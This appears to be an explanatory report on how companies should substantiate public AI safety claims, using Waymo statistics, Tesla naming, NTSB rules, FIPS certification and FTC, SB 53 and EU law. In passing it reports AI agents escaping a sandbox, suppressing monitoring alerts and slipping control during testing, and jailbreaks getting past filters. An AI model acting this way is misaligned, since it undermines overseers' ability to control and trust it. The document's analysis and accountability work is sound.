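Because Waymo publishes the miles driven, a reader can work out the number of crashes. The 95% reduction is based on three serious crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo also publishes confidence intervals, and a sceptic can use the mileage to check them.

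Estimating the human benchmark takes more judgement. Waymo builds it from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. People fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or for crashes that deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

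Using the wrong unit can distort the comparison just as much. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make the same taxis look almost twice as dangerous.

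Waymo's own researchers do most of this work. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, analysed the first 56.7 million miles. The online figures apply the same methods to newer data without peer review, but anyone can download the mileage, the list of crashes and the benchmark data and repeat the calculation. The list of crashes comes from reports that Waymo must file with the federal road safety regulator, which can investigate gaps, so it is a better source than a company's private log.

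The methods also follow RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a published checklist for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. Among other things, it requires both sides of the comparison to count the same kind of crash on the same kind of road. It also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one car drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Each goes 250,000 miles further per crash than its benchmark, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second 50% fewer.

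Waymo's John Scanlon led the work on both the RAVE checklist and the human benchmarks, and Waymo's researchers assessed their own study against the checklist. His co-authors on RAVE included researchers from universities, insurers and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so the checklist doesn't reflect only Waymo's views. Still, when a company helps write the rules for judging its own work, someone outside the company needs to apply them.

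Crashes that deployed an airbag in the Waymo vehicle were 95% below the benchmark. Airbags deploy in empty cars too, which weakens the objection that Waymo's injury figures are lower because its cars sometimes drive empty. The precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's own cars have had, so a bigger human total would hardly change it. That weakens the critics' other objection, that 271 million miles is negligible next to the trillions Americans drive each year.

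The figures have other limits. The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk ones, so the figures don't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. They also pool every software version since the service began, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. When Waymo releases a new version, the existing record therefore reflects only how earlier versions drove. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

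Waymo also doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful result. In the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it matched the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure again follows from the rule of three. One death, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

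AI companies should publish the denominator in the same way. "Our monitor stopped 40 incidents" means little without the number of agent runs it watched. Failures are harder to count for AI systems than for cars, because a crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, while a successful jailbreak may leave nothing that the operator recognises. People also search for ways to make AI systems fail and share them online, which other drivers don't do with Waymo's cars.

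AI companies also have no equivalent of the RAVE checklist, so each can choose the comparison that makes it look best. If 271 million miles of driving are too few to measure the rate of road deaths, no amount of data from ordinary use will be enough to measure the chance that an AI system contributes to a catastrophe.

### Tesla's "Autopilot" and the British alternative

A company can make a safety claim through a product's name, without any numbers. From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised driver assistance features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It described a system able to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", but the cars needed a driver who was watching the road.

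California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers in the state, brought a case over this wording. On 16 December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding that both names were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). According to Electrek (2026), the ruling described Tesla's naming as part of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. That may be a fair complaint about a slow regulator, but the DMV's knowledge of the names doesn't reduce the danger to a driver who takes "Autopilot" literally.

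The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the sales suspension. On 17 February 2026, the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so it kept both licences. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

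Tesla has sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that it wrongly portrays the company as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Customers have had less success than the regulator. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group.

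The DMV reached a decision more than four years after the first of these advertisements. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can instead set rules in advance by reserving particular words or symbols for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. A business that uses a reserved term to promote any other vehicle commits an offence. A second offence covers marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, even if it uses no reserved term.

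The Act can do this because it also defines self-driving. A vehicle must be able to travel without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in case they need to intervene, and the safety principles for authorised vehicles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than Waymo's benchmark, which also includes careless and incompetent drivers.

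An AI company should therefore expect sceptics to read its product names as claims. If a firm calls a filter "Jailbreak Shield", a footnote about the attacks that get through won't undo the impression the name gives. Reserving words by law would be harder for AI than for cars. Whether a car is "self-driving" depends largely on whether somebody has to watch the road, which is a yes-or-no question. "Safe" and "secure" are matters of degree, no authority yet decides which chatbots qualify, and a filter that qualifies one month might not qualify the next.

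### Why Boeing could not explain its own accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 flying from Portland, Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Under its "party system", companies with relevant expertise help establish the facts. Boeing was a party because it built the aircraft, but only the NTSB analyses the evidence and determines the probable cause.

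Federal rules, which FindLaw reproduces, prohibit parties to an NTSB investigation from releasing information from it before the NTSB does, unless they have approval. They may use the information internally to fix a safety problem. The NTSB also has each party sign an agreement that bars lawyers and insurers' representatives from taking part on its behalf, and participants must certify that they aren't taking part to prepare for litigation.

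A manufacturer knows more about the machine than anyone else, so investigators need its help. It also has the most to gain if the public blames the crew or the maintenance staff. If each party could brief reporters, they would compete to get their version out first, and investigators would spend their time correcting them. The NTSB's guidance to companies, *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), gives the rule of thumb that a company can usually say anything after an accident that it could have said the day before.

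An airline may therefore give the aircraft's age and the date of its last major inspection. It may not claim that the aircraft had no maintenance problems relevant to the accident, because that is a judgement about the cause. A manufacturer may describe how its equipment works in general, but it may not describe how the equipment performed during the accident or deny that it contributed to the accident.

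On 25 June 2024, Elizabeth Lund, a senior Boeing executive, briefed journalists about quality improvements and discussed the door plug. In a letter to the company two days later, the NTSB (2024) objected that she had released non-public information and speculated about possible causes. Some of what she told reporters was wrong or new to the investigators. She had also described the investigation as a search for the person who did the work on the door plug, although the NTSB's task is to find the cause, not to assign blame. The letter was the agency's second warning to Boeing that year.

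Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the information it produced. The NTSB also decided to subpoena company witnesses for a hearing in August, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not ask questions. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) adds that the agency would give details to the Justice Department, which was already investigating the company over earlier conduct. Newsday reports that Boeing apologised and that the NTSB had no power to fine it. Losing access to the evidence is still a serious penalty for a company that wants to know what went wrong with its own aircraft.

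Tesla objected to the NTSB's restrictions on releasing information during an investigation in 2018, after a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. The agency removed Tesla from the investigation after the company issued a statement that the agency called incomplete and speculative about the cause (NTSB, 2018). Tesla maintained that it had left by choice. It argued that an agreement preventing the release of information "for over a year is unacceptable" to a company that believes in transparency (Fortune, 2018). A year is a long time for other owners of the same car to wait, but Tesla was offering its own interpretation of a crash that might have been its fault, and the public had no way to check it.

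The expectation for AI is that someone other than the company under investigation should explain the cause. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was the manufacturer and operator, and it also published the main technical report. METR and Redwood Research investigated too, but only with the access OpenAI chose to give them. In an aviation investigation, OpenAI's engineers would have contributed to an inquiry run by another organization, which would have announced what went wrong.

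An AI company can adopt part of this without a new agency. After an incident, it could write: "On Tuesday a test model left its sandbox and reached an outside server. We stopped it after three hours and have closed the connection it used. An outside team is investigating the cause and will publish its findings." It should not add "our monitoring worked as intended" until that team has reported.

Applying the full rule of silence to AI would be a mistake, because AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, which has its own investigators and can subpoena records. If OpenAI had stayed silent after the breach, nobody else would have had a duty to tell the public what had happened. Speed also matters more than it did with the faulty door plug, because attackers may be using the same weakness against other companies, which need a warning within hours. A year-long inquiry could also end after the developer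 had retired the model. Learning from accidents has made flying very safe, but it is a poor way to manage harms that would be unacceptable even once.

### What "FIPS 140 validated" means

Encryption software is the closest comparison to an AI filter because it also has to withstand people trying to break it. FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data. NIST, the US standards institute, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run its validation programme.

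As NIST explains, a vendor that calls its product "FIPS 140-3 compliant" believes that the product meets the requirements but has not put it through the validation programme. An accredited independent laboratory has tested a "validated" product, the programme has checked that testing, and the module has a certificate number. The word "compliant" is therefore evidence only of the vendor's opinion. That opinion may well be right, but a careless or dishonest vendor can make the same claim.

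Anyone can check the stronger claim, that a module has been validated, in NIST's searchable *Validated Modules* database. It lists every certificate the programme has issued, with details of each module and its security policy. The validation logo is NIST's certification mark. Vendors may use it only for listed modules, and NIST can withdraw permission. Validation doesn't mean that the government endorses the product.

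The claim also covers only what was certified. A messaging app that contains a validated module may advertise "FIPS 140-3 Inside", but the certificate belongs to the module. The app could encrypt messages perfectly and still store an unprotected copy of each one. Similarly, a developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, can say that its management system is certified, but calling its chatbot "ISO certified" would mislead nearly everyone.

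The distinction between "validated" and "compliant" matters when federal agencies buy encryption. Where an agency needs encryption, NIST treats an unvalidated module as providing no protection, as if the data were plain text. This is harsh, because unvalidated encryption may be excellent, but it gives vendors that want government customers a strong reason to pay for the test. They would not have that reason if buyers accepted "compliant" as nearly as good.

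For AI, this creates the expectation that words such as "certified" and "validated" come with a certificate that readers can look up, which should name the standard, the laboratory, the version and the test conditions. A claim to be "aligned with" NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the equivalent of "compliant" rather than "certified", because the framework is voluntary and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it.

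Frequent updates make certification difficult even in cryptography. A FIPS certificate covers the module version and operating environment that the laboratory tested. If the vendor changes the code to fix a security flaw, the new version is not validated, although the old one still is. NIST nevertheless strongly recommends installing the fix. Customers may therefore have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a patched one without a certificate.

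An AI filter would constantly need recertification, because its operator retrains it whenever a new jailbreak appears. If certification took months, a company could keep its certificate only by leaving the jailbreak unfixed. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change, with automated monitoring between full reviews. Under such a scheme, a small retraining could require only a fixed set of checks, while a new model would trigger a full review. Someone other than the company should decide which retrainings count as small.

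Certificates can also become outdated when the product hasn't changed. NIST scheduled the remaining certificates under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026, after which new federal systems can't use the products they cover. Cryptographers can plan such a change years ahead because attacks that defeat a whole standard are rare, whereas attackers may find a new way past an AI filter within a week of its certification.

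The biggest obstacle to certifying AI filters is that laboratories have no agreed standard to test them against. FIPS 140 sets out requirements that a cryptographic module either meets or doesn't, but nobody has agreed how many hours of expert attack an AI filter should survive, or which failures are bad enough to refuse a certificate. Until there is such a standard, an AI company can honestly publish how an outside laboratory tested a named version and what happened, but it has no basis for calling that version "validated".

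## What the law requires of a public safety claim

A company can break the law through what it says about an AI filter, even though no law yet sets how many attacks the filter must survive. In the United States, the FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. California, New York and the European Union have added rules specifically for AI developers. A developer that sells shares to the public also has duties to investors.

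### How American law defines a deceptive claim

Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably, about something that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to show that the claim actually deceived anyone.

The FTC starts with the overall impression the whole advertisement gives, taking into account what the company left out. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. For example, "Our filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests" gives the impression that the figure covers every kind of dangerous request. A linked page explaining that staff tested the filter only on requests about chemical weapons might not correct that impression.

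The FTC judges a claim by how a reasonable person would understand it. An American bakery can sell "Danish pastry" even if a few customers believe it comes from Denmark. But if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. When an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For example, parents choosing a chatbot for a teenager probably wouldn't ask which attacks the 99% figure covers, though security engineers might.

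The claim also has to be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material, so a company that advertises a safety figure would struggle to argue that the figure didn't matter to customers.

The FTC generally doesn't pursue companies for exaggerations that ordinary people don't take seriously, or for honest opinions whose source and limits people understand. But it refused to excuse a seller that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase lent weight to the seller's other exaggerated claims. Similarly, the phrase "next-generation protection" might be harmless on its own but become a problem when it appears beside an unsupported 99% figure.

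### The duty to have evidence first

A claim can be true and still unlawful. The FTC's 1984 policy statement on substantiation requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it, because people assume such a basis exists and would rely on the claim less if they knew it didn't. If a company advertises in January that its filter is 99% effective but first tests it in March, it has broken the law even if the test confirms the figure. The FTC may consider the later result when deciding whether to bring a case or how strict an order to seek, but the result can't replace the evidence the company should have had in January.

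How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. A claim about chemical weapons needs strong support because a false one could contribute to deaths and a broader test would cost an AI company little. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a law firm's summary, notes that safety claims generally need more support than others and that tests should fit the claim. The test of 2,000 prompts might therefore support a claim about chemical weapons but not one about dangerous requests in general.

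If an advertisement names its evidence, with phrases such as "tests prove" or "studies show", the company must have at least that evidence. *Dietary Supplements*, the FTC's guide for sellers, gives the example of an advertisement claiming that "university studies prove" a mineral improves athletic performance. The seller must have university studies, and a customer's testimonial or a chemist's opinion would not be enough.

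"Tests prove that our filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests" is therefore riskier than "Our filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests." The company could try to support the plain claim by combining its test with other evidence, such as an expert's analysis of how the filter works. If it writes "tests prove", it needs more than one test, and the tests have to be good enough to establish the claim. "Independent tests prove" also requires the tests to be independent, which was part of the FTC's dispute with Evolv. "In one test in March, our filter blocked 1,980 of 2,000 requests for help with chemical weapons" also specifies the evidence, but the company has exactly that evidence.

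### Workado and IntelliVision

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as more than 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind the tool correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. At that rate, the tool would misclassify about 470 of 1,000 AI-written blog posts, when the advertised accuracy implied fewer than 20.

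The problem was external validity. Workado had claimed that the model's training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the developers had trained or tuned the model for academic writing, whereas Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy.

An FTC official said that the detector "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison also depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human writing, which the agency's published analysis doesn't give. A coin would flag half of all human writing. If the detector caught 53% of AI text and wrongly flagged only 1% of human text, it would be far worse than advertised but still much better than a coin.

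The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none, on 28 August 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the agency on its compliance. The proposed order also required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. A rule like that would help customers of any AI safety product, because they could quickly see whether the company had tested what it was advertising.

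IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security systems. The Federal Register's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) includes a concurring statement by Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, that sets the claims against the facts the agency alleged:

| IntelliVision's claim | What the FTC alleged |
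|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not among the top 100 algorithms that NIST had tested |
| Trained on millions of faces | Trained on about 100,000 |
| Zero gender or racial bias | Error rates differed substantially by sex and race |
| Photos and videos can't fool it | Too little evidence for such a categorical claim |

Ferguson wrote mainly about the word "bias". He thought IntelliVision had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of its claim because it had not defined the word. A reasonable customer could take "zero bias" to mean equal error rates, although Ferguson did not accept that unequal error rates are the only possible definition of bias, or necessarily the best one. By the same reasoning, a company that calls its chatbot "safe" might need evidence that the chatbot refuses dangerous requests, protects private data and doesn't harm vulnerable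 users, even if the company meant only one of these.

The FTC's order, finalised by a 5-0 vote, lets IntelliVision make claims about accuracy, bias or spoofing only if it has "competent and reliable testing". Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate. IntelliVision must also record the dates, methods and results, the number and source of the images, and anything that contradicts the results. An AI company that kept the same records for its filter, including the failures, could answer most of the questions a regulator would ask.

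Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, and the orders bind only them. The orders still show what the agency is likely to ask of other companies. AI companies have less guidance on how good a test has to be. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing.

### California's SB 53

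California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and comply with a safety framework, and they may not mislead anyone about their compliance.

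SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a frontier model could contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A frontier developer's claim that it blocks requests about chemical weapons could therefore fall under SB 53. OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT's responses to suicidal users probably wouldn't, because those harms usually affect one person at a time.

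The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a developer might announce that all its traffic passes through a filter against biological weapons, unaware that one channel bypasses it. The developer made the statement in good faith, but whether it was reasonable depends on what the developer did to check.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. The ban on misleading statements also covers smaller developers, but they don't face this penalty. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good faith exception and dropped a requirement for independent audits. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2%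 of annual revenue for any company that could receive it, though several statements could count as separate violations.

SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new model to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It doesn't require the developer to involve any evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. A developer that used them should give more than a list of names.

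### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as reaching its "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models at that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place.

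OpenAI answered that the framework required them only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It had explained this reading in the system card, and it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

In the system card, OpenAI explains that it treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. It also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, but it resolved that uncertainty in the opposite direction, concluding from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this capability. That conclusion may have been correct, but it also meant that OpenAI did not need the extra safeguards.

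The good faith exception covers only statements, so it might not settle such a case. Failing to comply with a framework is a separate violation, and OpenAI would still have to persuade a court that its reading of the framework was right. The obvious precaution is to clarify an ambiguous commitment before releasing the model it applies to. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment.

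Midas made a second complaint in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, says Midas found no such levels in the system cards for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it complies with the law and had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework. Midas objected that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

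SB 53 requires a summary of assessments made under the framework. If a system card reports results under a different scheme, readers can't tell whether OpenAI kept its promise, though OpenAI may have assigned the missing levels without publishing them. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and the Midas Project can't enforce SB 53 itself.

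### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act was originally much stricter than California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two as they stood in late 2025. At that point, New York's bill would have banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

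The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers. The state's attorney general will be able to sue them over false statements or missing reports and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A company that operates in both states can write one framework, but it should check each public statement against both laws.

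The European Union's AI Act regulates accuracy figures more directly. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is, which metrics it used, and what foreseeable circumstances could affect that accuracy. Under such a rule, Epic would have had to tell hospitals how it defined and measured the accuracy of its sepsis warnings. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

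Under existing EU consumer law, courts and authorities can already require a trader to prove a factual claim in its advertising, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient. This resembles the American duty of substantiation.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it.

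Signatories to the code commit to giving the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most capable models. They also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test each of these models, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators after a proper search. This commitment goes further than California's duty to disclose whatever outside involvement there was. Signatories give the full report to the AI Office but publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A developer that advertises "we comply with the EU code" should therefore not suggest that the AI Office has endorsed its safety claims.

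### When a developer sells shares

Securities law lets investors sue over statements that misled them. Anthropic published the filing for its first public share sale in October 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* relays a report that the sale could raise $100 billion or more. If a false safety claim in such a filing came to light and the shares fell by 10%, investors who bought in a $100 billion sale could seek up to $10 billion, which is 10,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

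A company that issues shares can be liable for a material misstatement in its registration document even if the mistake was innocent. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company can also be liable for fraud if its statements elsewhere, including blog posts and system cards, mislead investors, but then the investors must prove that it knew the truth or was reckless about it.

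Courts distinguish specific factual claims from vague praise. "We have strong safeguards" may be too general for an investor to rely on. "Our biological weapons filters run on all traffic" is a factual claim, and it would be false if the filters didn't run on contractors' traffic. Investors and customers learn nothing from vague praise, though it may be legally safer for the company.

In a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion may be misleading if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect. For example, "We believe our monitoring is effective" suggests that the company has looked into whether it is. If the belief rests on a single incident, or outside reviewers have given the company serious reasons for doubt, the company may need to say so.

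Forecasts get more protection because nobody can know the future. A federal law protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. It excludes forecasts made in a company's first public share sale, where the company has to rely on an older doctrine developed by judges. Neither the law nor the doctrine protects a false statement about the present phrased as a forecast. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose filings had warned of possible security problems without disclosing that the company had already found one.

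A company's statement is much easier to defend if it separates what the company has measured from what it expects. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Its best estimate in August had been just below that threshold. If the company had already concluded that it had met the threshold, "may" would have been misleading.

### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

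In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI while investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands covered incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC has not announced its legal theory, but the incident records could show whether the companies had grounds for the promises in their marketing.

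The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, and reportedly planned to send demands to outside organisations. Evaluators such as METR would be useful witnesses because they have seen evidence that the companies withheld from the public. An evaluator that expects to be questioned has good reason to keep careful records of what it saw and what it accepted without checking.

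State attorneys general have gone further and sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, alleging that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI advertised the chatbot as safe although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

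According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman answered that "no system is perfect" and that the company had added protections for young users and would keep improving them. The states will have to identify what OpenAI told the public, show how a reasonable parent would have understood it, and compare that with how the product behaved. General disclaimers may not help OpenAI much if its advertisements left a misleading impression.

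California sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the breach that its agents had already escaped. A claim of "constant oversight" is much easier to disprove than a claim that a system is "safe", because one long unwatched period would be enough.

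The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair competition law fits the case in some ways because the state doesn't have to show a catastrophic risk or prove that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. The penalties are smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per defendant for each violation, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

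*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the breach. By early December, neither the FTC nor any court had found that Anthropic or OpenAI broke the law in these matters.

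### Whether liability makes companies say less

Companies may respond to these risks by publishing less, and California's complaint gives them a reason to. It cites OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press. It also cites OpenAI's report to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK. A lawyer at another company might advise against volunteering anything similar. Securities law can encourage the same caution. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence violates the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

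But silence is also risky. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries, and a company selling shares must disclose its major risks. The FTC treats offering a product for sale as an implied claim that it is fit for its purpose, so a company that sells a filter it knows doesn't work can deceive customers without advertising it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the state also blames OpenAI for not answering detailed questions about other incidents.

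Vague wording gives a company only partial protection. Pure praise is fairly safe because people don't take it as fact. Claims such as "zero bias" or "blocks dangerous requests" are the riskiest because they sound factual but have several meanings. On Ferguson's reasoning, the company must substantiate every reasonable one. A precise account of a past test is safer because it has one meaning and stays true even if the filter later fails.

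Liability can also protect honest companies. A company that reports a 94.5% lower bound will lose customers to a rival that advertises 99% on the same evidence, unless somebody can stop the rival. Not all large developers oppose stricter rules. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but in August 2026 asked California to strengthen it, though an expert told Fortune (2026) that a stronger law might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

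The objection is therefore weak for claims of success, which a company can make safely by keeping to its evidence. It is much stronger for voluntary admissions of failure. SB 53's good faith exception doesn't help there, because the admissions are true and the risk comes from what they reveal. American aviation law handles a similar problem by barring the NTSB's conclusions about an accident from lawsuits for damages, while still letting injured people use other evidence. Legislators could similarly protect prompt, voluntary reports of AI failures without excusing the failures.

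## Publishing, withholding and correcting the evidence

A company can hold all the evidence the law requires and still mislead people if it cuts the important parts before publication or leaves a claim online after it is no longer true.

### What to publish on the day

Most people who read a launch announcement do so in the first few days. If the test report comes out a month later, few of them will go back to check, so the company should publish both together.

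STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is a good example for the report to follow. It covers tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it includes a three-page template. The developer describes the ability it tested and the threat it has in mind, gives a sample question and explains how it scored the answers. It also states which version of the model it tested and how it tried to bring out the model's full ability. It reports the results with their uncertainty and a human score for comparison, then explains what it concluded and what result would have changed its mind.

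A company could adapt most of this for a filter, with the unfiltered model as the comparison. Among the sample prompts, it could safely print a plain request for a nerve agent recipe, because anyone could think of it, but not a disguised request that got through the filter.

STREAM covers the report, but most people read only the announcement. When writing the announcement, a company can borrow a rule from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. Researchers who submit a paper there fill in a checklist whose first question is whether the claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. According to the conference's guidance, claims should match the results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalise. Researchers may mention a larger goal if they make clear that they haven't reached it. The conference also tells reviewers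 not to penalise honesty about limitations.

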